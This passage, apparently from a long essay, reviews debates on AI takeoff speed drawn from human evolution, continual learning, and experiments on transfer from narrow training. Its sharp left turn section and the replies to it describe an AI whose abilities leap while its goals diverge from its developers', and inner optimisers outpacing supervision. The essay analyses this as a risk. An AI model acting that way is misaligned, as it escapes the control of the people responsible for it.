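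Low usefulness and weak selection are harder to separate than the percentages suggest. Boyd and Richerson proposed that accurate copying is a burden until there are difficult skills to copy. If they are right, selection does not favour it in chimpanzees because it would be of little use to them. AI developers would not face that obstacle, because people have already written down so much for AI to learn from.

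### What developers might overlook

Ngo's lower figure is for developers, who have missed important ideas before. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple neural networks, much of the field dismissed neural networks for years. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

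Christiano could reply that fields often overlook big ideas, but AI Impacts found that sharp jumps in technology are rare. Ngo thinks AI may be different because training algorithms do most of the detailed design. Developers understand little of what happens inside their networks, so their intuitions may not lead them to the important idea.

The growth of computing power could also make a late discovery more disruptive. If a new idea adds ten units of ability on any computer, finding it ten years late makes the jump no larger. If the idea instead multiplies ability by ten, it adds 9 units on a machine that previously reached 1, and 9,000 on one that previously reached 1,000. Ngo tentatively guesses that AI research used to be more like the first case and has become more like the second.

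He also expects what he calls "capabilities misspecification", in which developers train for one set of abilities and get a rather different set. They may reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills generalise, as they did with the language model GPT-3. Training would then select for something other than usefulness, so the developers' desire for useful systems would do little to prevent a jump.

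Ngo himself argues, in Christiano's favour, that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. A system that writes well but gets facts wrong is still useful to someone who checks its work. Animals don't get this kind of help, so a hawk with superb eyesight that can't fly will starve. Partial abilities should therefore be useful earlier in AI development than they were in evolution.

One commenter calculated from Ngo's figures that Christiano has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent chance of being right, assuming that he is right only if the answer to both questions is yes and that the answers are independent. The commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. Ngo answered that he was rebutting a rebuttal of one piece of support for the original claim, and that with each step he became less confident that they were still arguing about the right thing. That seems reasonable,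 since the human example could fail as evidence about AI for reasons that neither question covers.

### Shah's replies and the monkey experiment

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, thinks the right question is whether AI developers would fail to find simple changes equivalent to those that led from apes to humans, rather than Ngo's question about animals. He says such changes to an ape must have existed, or humans would not have evolved.

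Shah also objects to calling the late arrival of culture an evolutionary oversight, because evolution was selecting for reproduction rather than culture. He compares evolution to a physicist who studies physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for a research project and learns it unusually fast. Nobody would say that the physicist had been learning algebra badly until then. Shah would expect gradual progress even from developers who searched as clumsily as natural selection, provided they kept judging AI by its usefulness.

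Ngo replied that culture eventually helps reproduction greatly, so one could equally say that evolution pursued reproduction badly. Shah agreed that this wasn't false but thought it unhelpful, and asked whether a monkey with a mutation for a little culture would have more children. This is a good question because natural selection can act only on such differences in reproduction. Models of social learning suggest that the monkey would have more children only under fairly narrow conditions.

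Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate the two views. For as many generations as it takes, breeders choose the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If evolution just took a roundabout route, the monkeys should progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, but if intelligence becomes useful abruptly whatever the route, they should make a leap like the one in human history. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a leap. Shah expected smoother progress, as long as the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture, and he didn't see why Ngo leaned the other way.

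### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky answered Christiano in September 2021, first in comments on the 2018 essay and then in a long online conversation. He accepted that progress towards general intelligence would probably look somewhat different if someone were selecting for it. But he argued that humans, like chimpanzees, were not selected for building nuclear power stations, and that selection for making handaxes and water pouches, and for outwitting other humans, was enough to produce brains that could build power stations.

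He concludes that a small change to an ape's brain can bring many abilities at once, whatever selection was favouring at the time. Christiano's argument explains why the change came late better than it explains why the change was so broad. In the school example, it is as if pupils who had learned to swim found that they could also play the violin. One possible explanation is that culture led selection to favour children who could learn whatever their elders knew, and the same ability would let people learn to make stone tools in one era and do algebra in another.

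Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by showing that AI might differ from evolution and then treating smooth progress as the default. This is only partly fair, because Christiano does give a reason for his default, which is that weaker versions usually come first. Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this, but he argues that a design with 95 per cent of the parts may have less than a tenth of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the human brain's machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

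The two men expected different things to happen before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | AI becomes steadily more valuable in many industries | Output grows by about 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly ends the world, partly because regulation slows adoption |
| Where the decisive system comes from | An industry that has already invested trillions of dollars | Quite possibly an unusual prototype that few others were trying to build |
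| AI that improves AI | Research doubles in speed, doubles again after perhaps six months, then after three | Mediocre systems may precede great ones by a month or even an hour |
| AI coding tools | Revenue starts below $10 million a year, then roughly doubles annually | Neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would be very surprising |

Christiano's guess about coding tools implies that they would earn at most about $320 million a year by 2026, but they already earn billions. He badly underestimated the pace, although he was right that many weaker products would come first. Yudkowsky had ruled out so little that almost no result could have counted against him. Christiano complained about this during the conversation, saying that nobody should claim credit for surprising developments without having predicted something in advance. Christiano is also uncertain of his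 own view, and gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Language models start with a culture

A later version of Christiano's argument concerns large language models, which developers train mainly to predict human text. Early hominins had little culture to learn from, so selection for the ability to learn it was weak at first and grew stronger only as culture accumulated.

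Language models, by contrast, could draw on the internet's enormous stock of human knowledge from the beginning, and training rewarded them for using it. Until AI systems add a great deal to human knowledge, that stock will grow slowly compared with the models. Models therefore face roughly steady pressure to make better use of a roughly fixed supply of text, so they should improve more gradually than hominins did.

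A model's abilities can improve unevenly even under steady selection pressure. It could train on physics textbooks for a long time and pick up only their vocabulary, then start to use their reasoning after some further improvement. The selection pressure has also changed across much of the field, which Christiano had said would not happen. Since about 2024, developers have put much more effort into rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. Christiano could fairly answer that developers were looking for usefulness all along and made this change to get more of it.

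### Search, mind and effects

AI development may resemble evolution in how it arrives at a mind, what kind of mind results, or what that mind then does to the world. Similarity in one respect doesn't establish similarity in the others, and Christiano and Yudkowsky often argue about different ones.

Christiano compares natural selection to the whole community of AI developers, who choose designs and training goals, whereas Hubinger and colleagues compare it to gradient descent in a single system. The difference matters because a system that suddenly gains an ability during training need not cause a jump in what the best available AI can do, since another company's system may already have that ability.

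Yudkowsky mainly argues that if one modest change made a brain far more general, an equally productive change to an AI probably exists, however much developers' search for it differs from evolution's. But neural networks differ from ape brains and already encode knowledge that no ape has, so a change that transformed ape brains may have no equivalent in neural networks.

Whether progress looks sudden depends on what people measure. Light-emitting diodes were inefficient for decades after their invention around 1960, then improved rapidly from the 1990s. The efficiency of lighting as a whole rose much more smoothly, because older lamps had been improving before diodes overtook them. A new AI design might likewise improve suddenly while the best available AI, of any design, improved at an ordinary rate.

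### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could breed fish or mice for how well they copy one another. Steady gains over many generations would support Christiano's view that selection had not been favouring such skills. If copying hardly improved until the animals became better at other things, and then improved quickly, Yudkowsky would have better evidence that some abilities arrive abruptly even when selection favours them directly. Evidence that selection for social learning strengthened just before hominin brains began to grow would also support Christiano, but it is hard to see how fossils could provide it.

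The record of AI development would support Christiano's view if every powerful system followed slightly weaker ones that already did much the same work for paying customers. It would support Yudkowsky's if a modest design change gave one system a wide range of new abilities that better-funded rivals lacked. Smoothly rising revenue is weaker evidence for Christiano's view than it appears, because Yudkowsky also expects profitable products before the decisive system. The size of the best system's lead over the second best would be more informative, especially if the leading developer had not spent more than its rivals.

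## Whether AI training loses what each generation learns, as evolution did

Christiano attributes the human leap to a change in what selection favoured, while Pope attributes it to culture, which let humans pass on some of what they learned. For most of the history of life before that, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. AI developers already save what their systems learn, so Pope thinks they have no comparable loss to eliminate and cannot get the same jump. He was answering Nate Soares, who had used human evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI that would also leave its makers unable to control it.

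### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. It probably wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection for skill in rocket engineering.

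As evidence that the change could be abrupt, Soares cites how humans broke the trends for other animals. Natural selection worked continuously, but once people had machines, they far exceeded every other species in flying speed, altitude and the weight they could carry. He adds that this didn't require anyone to redesign a brain, so an AI might make a similar leap without improving itself.

Soares calls this leap in abilities a "sharp left turn", and he expects alignment to fail at the same moment. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because these led them to leave more copies of their genes. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept those desires but didn't adopt reproduction as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. Soares thinks the same will happen with AI because a system can learn the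 same lessons about accurate reasoning from many different tasks, whereas nothing comparable moves its goals towards those of its developers.

He knows that some people attribute humans' lead to the invention of culture and doubt that anything within an existing culture could gain a similar lead, but he declines to argue the point. He also admits that most of the advance evidence he expects has already arrived, so people who are still sceptical will probably remain so until it is too late.

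### Pope's account of the human leap

Pope developed the reply about culture a year later. An ape spends decades learning where fruit grows and which neighbours to avoid. When it dies, its genes pass none of this on to its offspring. Apes that learned well may have had slightly more young, so the next generation may be born slightly better at learning, but it still has to learn from scratch.

Pope estimates how much learning this wastes. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, during which evolution makes one update:

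2 per second × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, assuming an update to a brain is at least as useful as an update to the genes. On this account, humans took off because they found a way to keep some of what brains had been learning all along, and brains themselves could go on improving gradually.

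The figure of 100,000 depends directly on the guess about how much culture preserves. If it were one part in ten million, culture would be only about 126 times as fast. That is closer to Perreault's estimate that artefacts changed about 50 times as fast as fossil bones, although an artefact's size is a poor measure of what its maker knew. Either figure would let culture overtake genes.

Neither figure implies that the change was sudden, however. If the share that culture preserved had risen slowly from almost nothing, the pace of progress would have risen slowly too. Pope's account explains a leap only if it includes something like the threshold in copying accuracy above which skills accumulate faster than people lose them.

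AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the resulting weights, rather than deleting the network after a billion steps and slightly adjusting the design of the next one. They usually start a new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each new model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier training runs together use only 11 per cent as much as the newest, so reusing their results perfectly would help little.

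Researchers have tried training with an outer and an inner loop, as in evolution, but haven't found a reason to favour the inner loop as heavily as evolution did. Pope cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same results.

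Pope says that for AI to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, developers would have to build an obvious inner optimiser whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car company using landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing about their own cars when that company's cars exploded.

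Pope also thinks people became able to do so many things because culture gave each generation a wider range of material to learn from than the one before, not because of a small change to the brain. If so, an AI should become more general as its training data become more varied, and evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in generality without new data.

He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other means. AI systems might do AI research or seek out data that teaches them useful skills, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly make learning thousands of times faster than before.

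### Whether animals lose so much

Pope's argument depends on knowing why the human leap happened. In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit (2023) says nobody knows this. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Parents teach and their young imitate, mothers influence offspring through hormones in the womb, and beavers leave their dams behind. If passing on more were so valuable, animals should already have evolved to use these channels much more, so Kulveit is suspicious of the idea that the channels could still provide a huge gain.

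He gives the example of mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, which seems to him plenty of capacity for learning by imitation. But an animal can recognise an action without being able to copy it. Apes copied very little in Herrmann and colleagues' tests, and monkeys generally copy even less, so the capacity may not have existed.

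Kulveit proposes instead that culture itself was new. In his account, once ideas spread from brain to brain faster than people forgot them, a second kind of evolution began, and it found fire, language and trade. To show how this differs from a wider channel between generations, he imagines a spell, a string of 128 ones and zeros, that raises the fitness of anyone who recites it by 50 per cent. Apes could have ample memory for the spell and still not know it. A species that tried a billion random strings every second for the age of the universe would almost certainly fail to find it, but the first group that did would immediately gain a large advantage.

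It is hard to decide between these accounts using evidence about living people. Human children absorb knowledge much better than young chimpanzees do, but Kulveit notes that culture has been shaping human genes for about ten thousand generations, so the children's talent for learning may be a result of the leap. Similarly, the fact that chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves doesn't mean that their wolf ancestors had some hidden harmlessness.

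One commenter replied that hormones and dams cannot carry general knowledge about the world, which requires symbolic language. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of discovery that could arrive abruptly. Another commenter thought farming was a better candidate for a sharp turn and asked why it began independently in six places. Those separate origins make it unlikely that farming, at least, arose by luck.

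Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's conclusion more than it helps Soares. If the human leap came from finding language, AI systems that already have language can't make the same leap again. They might still be missing some other discovery of similar value, but we can't tell from the human case whether one exists.

### Mowshowitz's reply and Pope's answer

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, thinks Pope's conditions are far too strict. He argues that an inner optimiser would be just as dangerous if nobody had built it deliberately, and that it wouldn't need a billionfold advantage as long as it was better than the outer process at what mattered. He also argues that supervision helps only if the supervisor can keep up.

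Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's two remaining routes to fast takeoff closely resemble human culture. An AI that does AI research is like people working out how to teach others, and an AI that gathers its own training data is like parents choosing what their children will learn. If many copies of an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed, he would expect progress to speed up by orders of magnitude. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial society for centuries and the information age for decades. A takeoff lasting a few years would continue that sequence, and he considers that sharp enough.

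Pope answered that his three conditions were only for a leap with the same cause as the human one, and that he had never offered them as the only way AI could go wrong. He also counts a leap as a sharp left turn only if alignment fails with it, so a fast takeoff alone would not be one. On the value of the human example, he put his disagreement with Soares in terms of probability:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a human leap if such leaps have general causes ÷ chance of one if they do not)

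"General causes" here means features of optimisation that would produce leaps in AI as well as in evolution. Pope takes Soares to believe that the chance of a human leap was close to 1 if there were general causes and close to 0 if there were not, which would make the leap very strong evidence for them. Pope believes the chance was close to 1 either way, because the waste in evolution was enough to produce a leap without general causes. The table starts from even odds that there were general causes and sets the chance of a leap at 1 if there were.

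| Chance of a human leap without general causes | Odds in favour of general causes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 |

Mowshowitz argues that the human leap must be at least some evidence for fast AI takeoff. He reasons that if people had taken millions of years to build civilisation, with steady gains throughout, it would seem crazy not to expect smoother progress from AI. Pope thinks such a world is close to impossible, and Mowshowitz later accepted that an inevitable outcome would not be evidence.

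Kulveit's doubts about the history are a good reason to put the chance that Pope's account is enough to produce the leap below 100 per cent. But even someone who puts it at only 50 per cent should treat the leap as evidence of at most 2 to 1 for fast takeoff. It is therefore too strong to call the leap "no evidence", and "weak evidence" seems about right.

### Systems that learn by themselves

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of AI. He distinguishes current training, which relies heavily on what people have already worked out, from autonomous learning, in which a system keeps improving by itself. Humans learned this way when they invented mathematics with nobody to copy, as did the game-playing program AlphaZero when it played against itself.

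Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, prefers a different analogy with evolution, which he finds both reassuring and concerning. He then considers the claim that abilities generalise further than alignment and the opposite claim, and traces much of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes. This distinction limits Pope's objection, because Pope describes how developers trained models in 2023, and that may not apply to a system that keeps learning after developers finish training it. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

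Pope answers that autonomous learning works only where a system can tell its better attempts from its worse ones. A model can then produce many attempts, train on the good ones and repeat. This works in chess, where the rules decide who won, and in formal proofs, which a computer can check. Most scientific theories and military strategies have no quick, reliable test, so the cycle eventually starts to reward attempts that only look good.

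Developers use a cycle of this kind when they train models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its working, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful working more likely. This looks more like evolution than the training Pope described does. A model might write 50,000 words, trying and revising several approaches, and receive a single score at the end, much as an animal's whole life affects evolution only through the number of offspring it leaves.

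The resemblance is weaker on the point that matters most to Pope, which is whether learning is kept. When an attempt succeeds, training adjusts the weights to make its steps more likely, so useful steps can survive. Genes, by contrast, cannot record what an ape saw or thought. The next attempt also starts from a model that already knows a great deal, whereas a newborn ape knows almost nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore relies more on the inner process but does not discard its results.

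### What a deployed model forgets

After training ends, AI looks more like Pope's apes. Companies normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026). The model can still learn from its context window, the text it can take in at one time, which in some models holds one or two million tokens (words or pieces of words). But this learning doesn't change its weights. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening another chat to test whether the model retained it.

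| How the system learns | What changes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training before release | Weights | Whatever training stored in them |
| Reading and reasoning in a session | Temporary state of the model | Nothing, unless someone saves it |
| Writing notes | Stored text | What the notes contain, if the model finds and understands them |
| Further training on records of use | Weights | New skills, possibly at the expense of old ones |

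Many products now save notes between sessions, so a new chat can draw on earlier ones. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Whether notes can replace real learning is one of the main disagreements about continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence.

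Byrnes thinks notes are not enough. In the discussion of his 2026 post *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines removing all linear algebra from a language model's training data, then giving the trained model several linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that went beyond the textbooks. A human student could after some weeks, because her brain would change as she read and she would begin to understand sentences that had meant nothing to her.

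A language model produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Later layers can build on earlier ones, but within one pass information never returns to an earlier layer. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, which in turn requires several simpler ideas. Byrnes argues that if such a chain is longer than the layers allow, the model can't follow it in one pass, and that writing notes doesn't help because on the next pass they are just more text the model doesn't understand.

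A commenter disagreed, arguing that when a model writes down a conclusion, its first layer can read what its last layer produced, so each note can save later passes some work. Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to write explanations that suit it especially well. In any case, AI research may seldom need ideas as unfamiliar as linear algebra would be to that model, because training has already covered the relevant fields.

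Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. Models already solve problems by writing out many more steps than they have layers, so the number of layers doesn't limit every kind of reasoning, but it could still limit how well they learn a new set of concepts. If Byrnes is right, models still lose much of what they could learn after release, and a method that saved it might bring a large gain. The commenter's view implies that companies are already recovering it gradually as models get better at writing and using notes.

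### Notes that other agents can use

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to take better notes. A model would write notes after one task, and its score would depend on how well they helped with later tasks. Some later tasks would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes, and a length penalty would keep the notes short enough to fit in the context window. The proposal was untested, and its author warns that the notes might become too dense for people to read.

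Notes also let one AI agent learn from another. Computers copy text perfectly, which removes one of the main obstacles to cumulative culture. But they also copy any mistakes, and a copy is useful only to an agent that can understand it.

Jonathan Cook and colleagues tested whether artificial learners could build on one another's discoveries in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024). Their agents learned by reinforcement in small simulated worlds. In one, they had to work out the right order to visit a set of goals. Each new generation could observe the previous one but also had to explore for itself. The researchers tested both agents that learned only in context and agents that trained new weights in every generation.

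In both cases, when agents balanced copying and exploring well, later generations did better than earlier ones and better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime. The tasks were simple and had clear rewards, so the results are weak evidence of how fast culture might develop among more capable systems. But they complicate Pope's picture, because some agents benefited from starting again with new weights. Networks can become harder to change after long training, so discarding some of what they have learned is not always a waste.

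### Learning without forgetting

Notes would matter less if a model could safely keep changing its weights. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what the model already knew. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and two tasks:

error on old task = (w − 1)²

error on new task = (w − 3)²

After training on the old task, w is 1. Training only on the new task moves it to 3, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4. Training on both together moves it to 2, where the error on each task is 1. A real network has many more weights, so some settings may suit both tasks, but training only on the new task doesn't favor them over settings that suit the new task alone.

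Developers therefore mix old examples with new ones, or freeze the original weights and add a small set of new ones. Transformer compares the added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for small changes but would not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. A commenter on Byrnes's post points to a 2026 method from the company Sakana AI that trains a second network to produce such weights from a document almost instantly.

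Google researchers have tried changing the design of the model itself. Their Titans system has a small memory module whose weights change when the model receives surprising input. Their later Nested Learning approach combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made models forget a little less. The model used to demonstrate it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

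*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update a model's weights using its ability to learn in context. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a demonstration of a new skill, and another copy, the student, learns to give similar answers without seeing it. Because both are the same model, the teacher's answers stay close to what the student would have said, which helps to protect older skills. Later sessions then start with what the model learned in earlier ones, which is much like what Pope says culture did for humans.

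Researchers still disagree about how much of what a model learns needs to go into its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, and asks when that isn't enough. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) questions the usual assumption that a lifelong learner should try to retain everything. Some knowledge becomes wrong as the world changes, so the best learner may forget selectively.

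Progress is also hard to measure, because a very capable model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a benchmark that separates a system's initial ability from its improvement, then tests whether the improvement lasts when the environment changes. Forecasts for continual learning differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that it might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Liu thinks a system with human-level learning would also have to find its own data and work out what problem it was facing, which nobody had demonstrated.

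### How much is left to gain

A widely used model may be losing a great deal of experience. If 100,000 copies each work for a day, they accumulate about 274 years of work. People have never been able to pool experience on that scale, and a model that could learn from all of it overnight might improve very quickly. This experience could be the kind of large store of wasted learning that Pope did not expect AI to have.

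The amount of learning that AI training loses is probably much smaller than the amount attributed to evolution. Many copies of a model do similar work and would learn the same things. Companies can also save records of that work and use them to train the next model, so some of the learning arrives a few months late instead of disappearing. If companies already recover a tenth of what is useful, recovering all of it would multiply the gain by ten, compared with the factor of 100,000 in Pope's estimate for culture. Nobody knows the true share, but every improvement in notes or retraining leaves less for a later breakthrough to add all at once.

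Continual learning could cause trouble for alignment even if abilities grew gradually. Developers now test a model before release and can expect its weights to stay the same afterwards. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning. Its developers would have to keep testing it, and a system that learned quickly could change considerably between tests.

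## What AI systems trained on narrow tasks show about generalisation

If the argument from evolution is right, an AI trained on a few tasks may become good at many others. Nobody can rerun human evolution to see how often this happens, but researchers can train an AI on one kind of task and test it on another. They have done this with both simulated agents and language models. The agents are a cleaner test because they started out knowing nothing. The language models have produced more impressive results, but they had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

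### Agents that learned to use tools

An early experiment at OpenAI set up something like the arms race that may have enlarged ape brains. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each moment the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. The agents got no points for touching the boxes or ramps.

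They learned to use both anyway. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. By 380 million games, the seekers had found a loophole in the simulated physics that let them stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. The scoring rules never changed, but each new tactic changed what the other team needed to learn. This fits Christiano's view that an ability can appear suddenly because the pressure to have it has changed.

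The researchers tested whether the agents had learned anything more general by giving them five new tasks in the same simulator, with the same objects and movements. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with untrained agents and with agents that had been rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, including locking a box and returning to the starting point. They were slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight.

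The most revealing task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had built shelters in millions of games learned this slightly more slowly than agents with no experience, although both reached the same final score. The researchers had reset the last layer of each network before the tests, which may have removed some of the agents' skill. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with one another for the agents to reuse them when trained on a new task.

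DeepMind's XLand agents were much more versatile. XLand is a simulated 3D world that generates terrains and games automatically. Each generation of agents began by learning from the best agent of the previous generation. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that the final agents could play a wide range of games they had not trained on, and failed completely only on a small share that were also impossible for people. A later DeepMind agent, AdA (2023), could work out an unfamiliar XLand game in a few minutes, about as fast as a person, without changing its weights.

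But the XLand agents practised on a huge variety of games, not a narrow set of tasks, and the test games came from the same generator. Their breadth therefore looks like a result of varied training, as Pope would expect. DeepMind didn't show that either kind of agent could do anything outside XLand, but there was little else to test. An agent that can only move around and handle simulated objects has no means of answering a question about history, for example.

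### Language models trained on games

Language models can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, which makes transfer much easier to test. They are first pretrained, mainly by predicting text. Researchers can then train them on a narrow task and see what else improves. This narrow training is usually reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and researchers often compare it with training the model to imitate someone else's answers.

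In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. The reward depended only on who won. They tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with some science and general knowledge. One of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base, has about four billion weights and had been through pretraining but not the usual later stages. Its average score rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent.

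The controls make this gain harder to dismiss. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to only 39.7 per cent. Training against random opponents failed, and training against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play, apparently because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The researchers also had another language model look for reasoning patterns in the transcripts. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculation transferred less well, appearing in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions.

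Models that already had more training gained much less. With self-play, the average score of a DeepSeek model that could already reason well rose only from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent. The results on games also suggest that the base model was easy to improve. It won 19 per cent of games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across the three training games and three new ones, and self-play raised this to 60 per cent. But an ordinary model trained to follow instructions won 58 per cent without any self-play. Much of what the base model lacked may therefore have been the ability to follow rules and give a usable answer, which many kinds of training would teach.

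In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on two visual games. In Snake, it chose moves for a snake that had to reach apples without crashing. In the other game, it judged whether an object had rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. Training on both games raised its average score from 47.7 to 50.6 per cent in mathematics and from 45.7 to 47.7 per cent on college-level questions in many subjects. The gains were much larger in geometry and in arithmetic problems about pictures of blocks.

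The controls for Snake alone show where the improvement came from. The prompts included advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. The researchers trained one version without this advice, and another that kept it but had random moves labelled as the correct answers.

| Test | Before training (%) | Snake (%) | Snake without the advice (%) | Snake with random answers (%) |
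|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.7 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 50.1 | 47.5 |
| Arithmetic about blocks | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 55.4 |

Random answers brought little improvement, so the model did learn something from playing well. But without the mathematical advice, the small gain in mathematics nearly disappeared. The large gain on blocks remained, but several models that other teams had trained on mathematics or visual reasoning also scored around 80 per cent on those problems. The original model probably had a weakness there that many kinds of practice could correct.

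### Training on mathematics and puzzles

AI companies have put far more effort into mathematics than into noughts and crosses, so it matters more whether mathematical training helps elsewhere. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other areas. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation.

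Those models also differed in size, design and data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitating a larger model's solutions.

| Tests | Before training (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
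| Conversation, common sense and following instructions | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The paper prints the model's average score as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0, so the table uses 51.0. About two thirds of that gain came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent. The imitation-trained model did slightly better on planning, so the base model had probably been failing for some simple reason. In medicine, the gain was less than three percentage points. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics damages other skills less than imitation does, but brings only limited gains outside mathematics.

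The best evidence of transfer in 2026 is in the other direction, from puzzles to mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a model with seven billion weights, on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics. They then tested it on 100 olympiad-style problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The model solved 16 per cent before the puzzle training. Imitating puzzle solutions raised this to 23 per cent, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 29 per cent. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions raised it to 36 per cent instead.

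Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model carry out longer chains of calculation and checking, but also made it 80 per cent less likely to abandon a failing approach and go back. The bonus for unusual solutions was a response to this side effect, and it restored some of the lost flexibility.

Each stage added only six or seven problems out of 100, so chance may account for part of the difference between methods. The model imitated puzzle solutions from DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model that had presumably trained on plenty of mathematics. After imitating them, the model checked its work about four times per mathematics problem, which it had hardly done before. It may therefore have picked up habits that DeepSeek Reasoner had partly learned from mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to better use of mathematical knowledge that the model already had.

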